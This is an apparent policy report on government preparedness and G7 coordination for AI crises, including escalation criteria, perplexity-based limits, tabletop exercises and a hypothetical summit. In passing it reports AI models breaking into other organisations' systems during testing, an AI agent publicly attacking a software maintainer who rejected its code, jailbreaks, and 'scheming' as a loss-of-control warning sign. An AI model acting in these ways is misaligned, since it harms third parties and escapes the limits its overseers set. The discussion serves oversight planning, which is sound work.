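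Chatham House proposes writing the rules in calmer times, but this helps only if the drafts are good. Officials had wanted some of the PATRIOT Act's powers before the September 11 attacks gave them the chance to get them. In an AI emergency, security agencies or AI companies might be the ones with draft rules ready. That is a good reason to publish drafts early, while critics still have time to read them.

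The G20 leaders of 2008 asked governments to make sure temporary measures were unwound in a "timely, well-sequenced and coordinated manner". Lutnick took no such precaution, and when he lifted his order he kept an open-ended right to bring it back.

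## What should governments settle before a crisis?

Bank supervisors acted within days in April because they already had the powers, the contacts and a list of banks. A government that wants to react as quickly to the next model has to decide which powers and contacts to acquire before it knows what the model can do.

Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and damage, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, so they were of little use against COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, expect this method to work badly for AI too, because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks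 more than two years away, which excludes much of what people fear from advanced AI.

Governments can instead build abilities that would help in many different crises, as American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already do. For example, a tested list of people who can take a model offline is useful whether criminals have stolen the model or found a jailbreak, whereas a stockpile of one vaccine helps against only one virus.

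### From scenarios to abilities

Mengesha and colleagues' August 2026 study covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The researchers describe each kind by three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three such features give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. The July break-in at Hugging Face would count as unintended harm from an AI that few people could access and that acted without human approval. An attack by criminals who had jailbroken a public model would differ on at least the first two features.

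Four kinds of crisis would give 32 scenarios, though the study's library has 28 or 29 (the paper mentions both numbers). Filling in every combination makes it harder for planners to choose only the disasters they already worry about. The United States once based its list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

The study defines a capability as an action applied to a target. "Contain" plus "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that people are using. There are 65 such pairs. For each scenario, a rater works through these steps:

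1. Decide what the capability would mean in this scenario, and find the earliest point at which a government would need it, know that it needed it, and be able to use it.
2. If the scenario never creates a need for it, stop.
3. Rate its effectiveness on a three-point scale, from negligible to major.
4. Decide whether the response would fail without it because nothing could replace it.
5. Rate the side effects on three points, from money and effort alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk.
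6. Decide whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

The study doesn't rate the June shutdown of Fable 5, but its steps fit the case well and show differences that a single overall score would hide. Officials saw a need to contain the model once they heard about Amazon's jailbreak. The shutdown's effectiveness is doubtful, because Anthropic found that other companies' models could write the same attack code. A new classifier later blocked the technique, so there was a substitute for the shutdown. The side effects were considerable, because every customer lost access. The government improvised the shutdown within a day, though on doubtful legal grounds.

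### Does coordination really come first?

The finished ratings don't say what to buy. A government also needs a rule for choosing, and the pilot tried five:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
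| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | it is load-bearing and the scenario threatens human survival |

Mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it was willing to accept. Under the "decisive only" rule, however, cutting off a deployed model ranked highest. It satisfied the rule in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions did so in only 4 per cent.

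This evidence is thin because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It holds the ranking "lightly". The method may also overrate coordination. Raters assume that any later step a capability depends on is already in place, so a joint decision is scored as if someone could carry it out. In June, even perfect coordination would have given the allies no power over Anthropic.

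The better argument for starting with coordination is that it takes few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Allies could also exchange scenario lists without revealing any intelligence. But some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and all but one of the 13 would usually take preparation. A government that had only good contacts would still be unprepared for those scenarios.

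### What makes a good trigger?

The study deliberately leaves out when to act. A trigger would specify this. It is a condition fixed in advance that, once met, starts a stated government action. A hypothetical example is: "If a model takes over the test network in any run, the testing institute phones its foreign counterparts within six hours." The word "serious" in the plan for a G7 high-level group is too vague to be a trigger.

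Some triggers could work automatically. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers from escalation that somebody has to authorise. Automatic action makes sense for steps that are easy to reverse, such as a phone call or a short pause in a test. A named person should decide whether to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on.

The condition must also be observable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A developer's safety team should look for scheming, but a minister could hardly act on it until experts had agreed how to measure it.

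In his earlier paper on coordination, Mengesha suggests a registry of plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority could then spot gaps, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the company. Companies with good plans might win public contracts more easily, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act.

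He expects resistance, because a company that commits itself in advance loses room to bargain. The same is true of governments. The Trump administration has kept its thresholds for reviewing models secret, and Lutnick left himself free to restore the June order on any grounds. A registry limited to simple commitments, such as who calls whom, would have a better chance of being adopted.

### Eight criteria and the Hugging Face break-in

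*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) and a companion paper on designing the criteria contain the most detailed public proposal for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The proposal sorts incidents into three groups: "escalate" (governments need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response).

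OpenAI's July disclosure makes a good test. The answers below apply the criteria to what is publicly known, and are not the researchers' own.

| Criterion | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes |
| 2. Is it outside the scope, for example military? | No |
| 3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Yes, if a temporary escape counts as losing control |
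| 4. Does it share a cause with other incidents? | Probably |
| 5. Was there harm, and was it severe? | Harm, but no public sign that it was severe |
| 6. Did containing it need several countries? | Not clearly |
| 7. Did it do permanent damage across borders? | None known |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness? | Yes |

A "yes" to criterion 3 means immediate escalation. But if "losing control" means that the developer can't regain control, the break-in would instead trigger an alert under criterion 8. The researchers' examples don't settle which meaning applies. They gave only an alert to a case in which an AI agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Governments that adopted these criteria would need to define loss of control first, or they would spend the first call arguing about the definition.

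Criterion 4 may be the most useful for this case. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic checked its own tests after the break-in and found three tests in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet. Considered together, these embarrassing accidents at three companies may point to a supplier that somebody needed to call.

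The criteria would have worked badly for Mythos in April. Nobody had used the model to do harm, its weights had not leaked, and Anthropic had not lost control of it. Hacking ability is not on the list for immediate escalation. Mythos would therefore have been classed as "discard", or nobody would have assessed it. This is not a major fault, since the system was designed for incidents, but governments would need a separate trigger for dangerous abilities that nobody has misused yet.

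Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten earlier cases, five of which came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They chose the cases and made the judgements themselves, so other assessors might disagree. Their criticism of existing laws is more convincing, since anyone can check it against the texts:

- Many rules wait for harm. By their reading, stolen model weights count as a critical incident under California's SB 53 only if death, injury or property damage follows. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require governments to report a single case of smallpox.
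- Some thresholds are too high and others too vague. SB 53 uses figures such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act refers to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer can't easily count.
- The laws assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss many small ones with the same cause.
- They expect an incident to have a beginning and an end. The gradual psychological effects of chatbots on millions of users have neither.

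In most kinds of incident, the developer sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it. LawAI therefore wants mandatory reporting, backed by powers to investigate and to see how companies use their models internally.

### Could one number set the limit?

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that these limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In September, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026).

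To calculate perplexity, testers show the model a passage and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a perplexity that no company's model could go below.

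In a post on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, developers would agree on the limits and would have to prove their safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the proposal.

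A single number is attractive to governments because testers can measure it without letting a model attack anything. Testers could also use new, secret texts so that companies couldn't train for the test, and nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

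Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit. Companies could also report a higher perplexity by measuring the chatbot instead of the raw model, since chatbot training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A sudden fall in perplexity could still be a reasonable trigger for a full set of tests, though that would be a much smaller role than OpenAI has in mind.

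The same post raises a problem with another simple measure, training compute. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than that, so some of the year's most important models seem to fall outside the definition.

Direct tests of dangerous abilities are probably a better basis for a trigger, but they go out of date, as AISI's The Last Ones did within months. It would be more sensible for an agreement to name the institutes that choose the test and let them replace it.

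### What happened when officials practised

In exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. In the second round, a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so putting pressure on the first company no longer helped.

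Players in table-top exercises lost time debating what they were facing, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a report on the exercises by RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and no independent way to check the developer's account of its model. Acting against a company the state had backed also meant admitting a failure, which would be difficult for France if the model were Mistral's. Players found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than silence or a general warning. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

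The organisers wrote a scenario likely to raise these problems, so the results don't show how often they would occur. But the same problems dominated in all three countries.

A harsher American exercise shows how much can depend on knowing who is responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

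Before players knew who was behind the attack, they wanted incompatible responses. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They found some measures that made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a detailed response plan, and thought the United States had neither written one nor built the means to carry it out.

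Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the results partly reflect what researchers think officials should worry about.

Other exercises have covered more ground:

- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, another report in the RAND series, describe ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.
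- Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.
- In July, members of two US House committees played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the organisers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations.
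- The US Army brought in executives from 14 technology companies for a simulated cyber war set in 2027, Breaking Defense reported.

In the European and Los Angeles scenarios, everyone in the room belonged to the same government. On a real call between G7 leaders, one government might have a full test report while the others have only a press release. A useful G7 exercise would give the American team the full report, let it choose what to share, and see what the other teams decide with only that information. The finance ministers' planned exercises could try this on a small scale.

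### Which plans already exist?

RAND's *The case for AI loss of control response planning* (October 2025) includes an outline for a response plan. An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture at developers. In Britain, a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. It makes recommendations on emergency powers, incident reporting and a national AI security strategy (recommendations summarised in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Chatham House also proposes preparing protocols in advance, for instance by extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

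Britain has not yet given ministers a clear power to withdraw an AI model. In 2026 it tested all 23 of its national response capabilities, with outside scrutiny for the first time, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body in charge of working out what an AI crisis would require across departments. China has gone further on paper by including AI incidents in its national emergency plan.

For the United States, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, provide a useful starting point. They considered three scenarios (loss of control, theft of a powerful model's weights, and a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon) and made ten recommendations. Progress on six of them has been uneven:

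| Recommendation in July 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | The SI Force is building a system for companies' early warnings |
| Government auditors inside companies | Six companies have agreed to hire their own outside auditors |
| An AI emergency unit | The SI Force coordinates departments but has no statutory authority |
| Response plans with triggers | No federal plan for a model that crosses a danger threshold |
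| A clear division of responsibilities | Several departments share the work, and Commerce acted without an interagency review in June |
| Fast communication with other countries | Washington and Beijing have promised a channel, but nobody has announced that it is working |

The Future Society, a policy group, counts three jurisdictions that have passed requirements to report AI incidents: California, New York and the EU. California's rules took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. None of the three was in force when Wasil and colleagues wrote, so the American government is now more likely to hear about an incident. It is much less clear who would then take charge. The SI Force could propose who should, without an act of Congress, before its 120 days run out on 12 February.

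## What could a crisis summit agree, and where would it fail?

The following example is hypothetical. On Monday 11 January 2027, an American AI company tells the US government that its next model can find thousands of serious software flaws. The model has also done much of the research for its own successor. The company plans to release the model in 14 days, on 25 January. So far the model has harmed nobody, and the company holds every copy. The United States chairs the G7 and Britain chairs the G20.

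The nearest real case came in August, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company did so because one of its models had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused training for two weeks. OpenAI presented this as its own decision, and no summit followed.

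The January case is harder because it involves two dangers, and delaying the release helps with only one. A delay gives hospitals time to prepare if criminals might use the model to attack them. But it does little if the model is speeding up the design of a stronger one, because the company's own researchers are already using it.

### The first day

On Monday morning the company's chief executive phones Washington. The SI Force is the obvious place to call, since Emil Michael is building its early-warning system, but executives tend to call whoever they know. Amazon's warning in June came up during a call about something else. By lunchtime the Treasury, the Pentagon and the White House may each have heard a slightly different account.

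The company also asks the NSA whether the model counts as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. It almost certainly does, so the government can ask for up to 30 days with it, 16 more than the company has allowed. The scheme is voluntary, so somebody has to persuade the company to postpone the release or the officials to hurry. The order tests only for hacking ability and assigns nobody to assess the claim about research.

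Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve speak to the big banks that afternoon, as they did on the day of the Mythos announcement. This time they will probably have to do it by video. In April the bankers "were in town for meetings that day", Kevin Hassett told Fox News (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026).

Allied leaders will hear the news from the company, if at all. Andy Burnham is the most likely to be told, because he was already phoning the heads of AI companies in November. He can tell Mark Carney, since Britain and Canada agreed in October to share more about the risks of frontier AI, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). The leaders of France, Germany, Italy and Japan, which are outside the Five Eyes, may learn from the newspapers.

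The only decision worth making on Monday is to start testing. Tests run during the 14 days cause no delay, so nobody has to accept one to agree to them.

### The first three days

CAISI and the NSA start work on Tuesday. AISI asks to start the same day, using the model on the company's own servers. If the White House wants AISI to wait its turn, as it reportedly did in September, Britain's results could arrive after the release.

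The institutes have cyber ranges ready to test the hacking claim. To check the research claim, they would rely mainly on the company's records of which work was done by the model and which by people. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their statement, acknowledges that these tools do not yet exist. Leaders could ask the company to stop using the model for research, but they would struggle to check that it had stopped.

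Ministers would talk before leaders do. Finance ministers could start most easily, because the G7 leaders' June statement already called for regulators, banks and technology companies to share information on frontier models, as MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) summarises it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, could call his counterparts without waiting for the G7 chair. He convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

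On Wednesday the G7 leaders and the president of the European Commission hold a video call, if Donald Trump agrees to chair it. He would probably bring several cabinet members. Marco Rubio, Bessent and Howard Lutnick joined him at the Evian lunch, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The other leaders would benefit from bringing someone who can interpret a test report. The company's chief executive explains the findings, answers questions and leaves before the leaders decide anything.

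Most of the wording they need already exists. In the Paris Call of 9 November, the signatories promise rapid alert systems and common methods of evaluation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain and Japan, which were missing from the first published list of signatories, so four of the seven G7 countries have signed. It does not list the United States, Germany or Italy. Trump is unlikely to adopt a French text unchanged, but his officials could borrow sentences from it. Realistically, the leaders could issue a short statement that they have spoken, that tests are under way, and that the institutes will share what they can by 20 January.

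### The first ten days

The first test results would arrive around Tuesday 19 January if the work takes as long as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 did in July. That would leave six days before the planned release. The results, like those in July, would cover only part of what the model can do.

Suppose the tests confirm the hacking ability but provide little evidence about the research. The easiest agreement is then a staged release, in which people who maintain important software get the model before the public does. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April. OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 in June and released the model to the public 13 days later.

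The leaders would argue about the list of early users. All the organisations that Lutnick readmitted to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz and Carney would each propose hospitals and power companies, and American officials would want to vet every one. The G7 has discussed a trusted partners scheme since June without producing one, so the leaders should avoid debating the principle again. They could begin with foreign organisations that already had Mythos through Project Glasswing and let each ally add, say, twenty names.

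The European Commission cannot withdraw a model that is not yet on sale in Europe, but it can open a dialogue with the company and get its promises in writing before sales begin.

Bessent also has to reach Beijing. If the incident channel that the two governments promised in September still isn't working, he can use his contacts from the trade talks. He would only need to say that an American model is finding weaknesses in common software and that few people can use it, without describing any flaws, and tell Chinese officials whom to call if they see something strange on their networks. No exchange in 2026 offers a tested precedent for this step.

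### The first month

By Wednesday 10 February, the early users have had the model for three weeks, and most of the software flaws it found are probably still unfixed. Repairs also lagged far behind discoveries under Project Glasswing. If the leaders wait for every repair, the public will never get the model. They could instead make the general release depend on fixes to the most widely used software and on safeguards that the institutes have tried to break. In June, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier and get Fable 5 back online.

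By now, the model's successor is a bigger problem. If the company's researchers have kept using the model, they may have built something stronger, and the January tests measured only last month's risk. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview were out of date by May. The leaders should therefore begin their second call by discussing what the company has built since the first.

Competitors will have advanced too. Mythos had a rival within about a month, so holding back one company's product for longer than that achieves little unless its rivals hold back theirs.

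The leaders also need to decide when any restriction ends. Lutnick's June order had no expiry date.

### Who would accept what?

The table gives a best guess for each party, based on what that party did and asked for in 2026. "Temporary halt" means that for a few weeks the company neither releases the model nor uses it for research.

| Party | Joint statement | Shared testing | Staged release | Restricted foreign access | Temporary halt |
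|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Yes, if it binds nobody | Perhaps, after American testers | Yes, Washington influences the list | Yes, he has done it before | Only if tests are alarming; he fears losing the lead over China |
| Allied leaders | Yes, it shows voters they are acting | Yes, they need their own evidence | Yes, if their hospitals and banks are on the list | No, they would lose the model | Probably, a short one costs them little |
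| European Commission | Yes, it wants a part in the decision | Yes, it would help to enforce the AI Act | Yes, it could make the terms binding | No, European firms would suffer | Perhaps, with strong evidence |
| US security agencies | Yes, if it reveals nothing secret | Only with close allies | Yes, they would be among the first users | Yes, it keeps the model from rivals | For the public, but not for themselves |
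| Financial regulators | Yes, it may calm markets | Yes, they cannot test models alone | Yes, banks get time to install fixes | No, banks in different countries depend on each other | Perhaps, though banks would lose a defensive tool |
| The company | Yes, it looks responsible | Perhaps, it fears leaks | Yes, it keeps its best customers | No, it would lose foreign sales | Only if rivals stop too |
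| China | Only if it helps write it | Perhaps, to learn how Americans test | No, it would get nothing | No, it objects to "digital hegemony" | Yes, for American models |

A staged release has the widest support among the parties whose consent matters. China would dislike it but cannot prevent it. A joint statement would be even easier to get but much less useful. The French safety group CeSIA complained that even the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). A text that Trump would sign in three days would probably promise less.

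Restricting foreign access has few supporters, but Washington can impose it alone. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that in June the EU avoided a public quarrel over the order and pushed for closer cooperation. According to techpartner.news, Ursula von der Leyen said at the Evian lunch that the EU's use of the best models was in both sides' interest because "our financial systems are interconnected". Allies would probably respond the same way in January, by asking for exemptions.

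They might get further by describing a staged release as a way to keep the model from hostile states. In November the United States joined eight partners in an effort to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. So the Trump administration will join an international group when it likes the purpose. But Bessent would then be asking Beijing for calm while Trump signed a text directed against China.

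### What the company wants from the meeting

The heads of AI companies now participate in summits in their own right. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Sam Altman held bilateral meetings with many of the leaders at Evian. He told them over lunch, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". He also said that OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law. Allies should therefore expect it to follow Washington if Washington and Paris give it opposite instructions in January.

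Companies have good commercial reasons to want international standards. Five days after Lutnick's order, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said after the lunch that such standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", Axios reported. Dario Amodei asked for a shared framework on who may use the most powerful models, according to Quartz (2026). With one in place, a company could plan for a restriction instead of learning about it from a letter on a Friday evening.

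RUSI adds that without a common standard each company has to negotiate with Washington alone, and that a company already in dispute with the government has little leverage. It also sees a temptation for developers to give the US government an early look at their models, because this can help them win contracts and keep competitors out. The company in the January case might therefore welcome an American review and resist a British one.

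Investors matter as well. In August, OpenAI tightened its safety practices over Astra, while Anthropic held that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two months earlier, Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that their different positions could put their releases on separate timetables.

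The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A company that stops alone loses customers to those that continue, but it loses much less if everyone else stops too. In September, OpenAI argued that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The leading company may always gain when the others have to wait, but the danger is still real, and that gain gives government leaders something to offer. They could ask the company to accept a halt on condition that the other leading American developers accept the same one.

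### A simple rule for delay

Allies could agree on every test result and still want different things. A simple rule shows why. A party favours delaying the release when

p × r × H > D

Here p is the chance that the model causes serious harm, r is the share of that harm that a delay would prevent, H is how bad the harm would be for that party, and D is how much that party would lose from the delay. H and D must be in the same units, such as billions of dollars. The numbers below are invented.

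Suppose p is 0.05 and r is 0.5. The United States has the most to lose from an attack, so its H is 300, but it also has the company, the sales and the lead over China to protect, so its D is 10. An ally has an H of 100 and a D of 1.

| Chance of serious harm (p) | US: expected harm prevented, against a cost of 10 | Ally: expected harm prevented, against a cost of 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Both prefer release |
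| 0.05 | 7.5 | 2.5 | US prefers release, ally prefers delay |
| 0.2 | 30 | 10 | Both prefer delay |

At 5 per cent, the two governments accept the same facts and are both being reasonable, but they disagree. The United States would lose three times as much as the other country from an attack, but ten times as much from a delay.

Each party changes its mind when p crosses D ÷ (r × H). For the United States that threshold is 10 ÷ 150, or about 6.7 per cent. For the ally it is 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent. Testing settles the argument only if it moves p out of the range between those two figures. If a week of testing moves the estimate from 5 per cent to 4, the leaders will still disagree.

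The leaders could also try to reduce D, the cost of delay. If rival developers agreed to wait too, the American cost might fall from 10 to 7. The United States would then prefer a delay even at 5 per cent, since the benefit of 7.5 would exceed the cost of 7.

Allies may also be able to compensate the United States for a delay. At 5 per cent, each ally gains 1.5 from the delay (2.5 minus 1) and the United States loses 2.5 (10 minus 7.5). Two such allies together gain 3, so in principle they could cover that loss and still gain 0.5. They would have to offer testers, computing power or intelligence, and it isn't obvious that Trump would value those at 2.5.

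The value of r depends on which danger the leaders have in mind. A later release might prevent half of the harm from criminals but very little of the harm from a model that is helping to build its successor. If r is 0.1, the expected harm prevented at 5 per cent falls to 1.5 for the United States and 0.5 for the ally, and both prefer release. The model would still be as dangerous as before, but delaying its release would be the wrong remedy, and the leaders would need to redo the calculation for a halt to its use in research.

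### What the rule leaves out

D depends on what rivals do. Officials who expect China to use every week of an American delay will put D very high. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That is plausible for a slowdown of a year, but a delay of two or three weeks would presumably have little effect in either direction.

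The rule also assumes that everybody believes the same p. If CAISI estimates 1 per cent from its tests and AISI estimates 20, the United States will want to release the model and Britain will want to wait, and testing will have made the disagreement worse. British officials might suspect that the White House had softened the American report, while their American counterparts might think Britain wanted a veto over an American product. There would be less reason for either suspicion if the two institutes ran the same tests on the same version of the model, starting on the same day.

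The rule also doesn't reflect who has the power to act. An ally's preference for delay has no effect unless the company or Washington acts on it. In June the positions were reversed, and the effect on Canada or Japan of losing Fable 5 apparently played no part in Lutnick's decision.

If p is 0.05 and leaders delay, then 19 times out of 20 there will have been no disaster to prevent, and critics will call the delay a false alarm. Mengesha warns that missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed, while false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. After a false alarm, a second delay would be harder to obtain than the first, even if the second model were more dangerous.

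### The likeliest failures, and what would help

- Washington cuts off foreigners without warning. It has done so once, so this is the failure to prepare for first. Allies should ask now for a standing exemption covering their testing institutes and a short list of defenders, a phone call before any order takes effect, and an expiry date.

- Nobody calls a meeting. The American chair may not want one, particularly about an American order. The other members could agree beforehand that their sherpas will hold a call within 12 hours if any two of them ask. It wouldn't be a G7 meeting without the United States, but it would get the same people talking.

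- The leaders spend the call arguing about what the model can do. Britain and Canada are already exploring coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office. The useful addition would be a promise from Washington that AISI may start on the same day as CAISI, in return for British help with the work.

- The statement commits nobody to anything. Leaders like the word "discuss". A one-page annex would help, naming an official, a task and a date for each promise. It could remain confidential, as long as the governments themselves had it.

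- The leaders postpone the release and forget about the research. In the Paris Call, developers promised to be able to shut models down "during training and internal use", and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Google and Meta are not on the list that Government.nl published. Leaders could ask any company in this position to adopt something like OpenAI's August procedure. According to Fortune, its monitoring tools are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff must pause the training run or test if they cannot show within another 30 that the alarm is false.

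- A rival releases something similar on day nine. On the first day, American officials should ask the other leading developers whether they have a comparable model and when they plan to release it. Lawyers would need to have the antitrust protection ready for any agreement to wait. With a Chinese open-weight model, leaders can do little except call Beijing before publication and get the most widely used software repaired.

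- A temporary measure becomes permanent because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting it. The leaders could let it lapse automatically after 30 days unless the institutes report a reason to renew it, and publish as much of that reason as they safely can. If the alarm turns out to have been false, a public account of why they acted will make the next one easier to believe.
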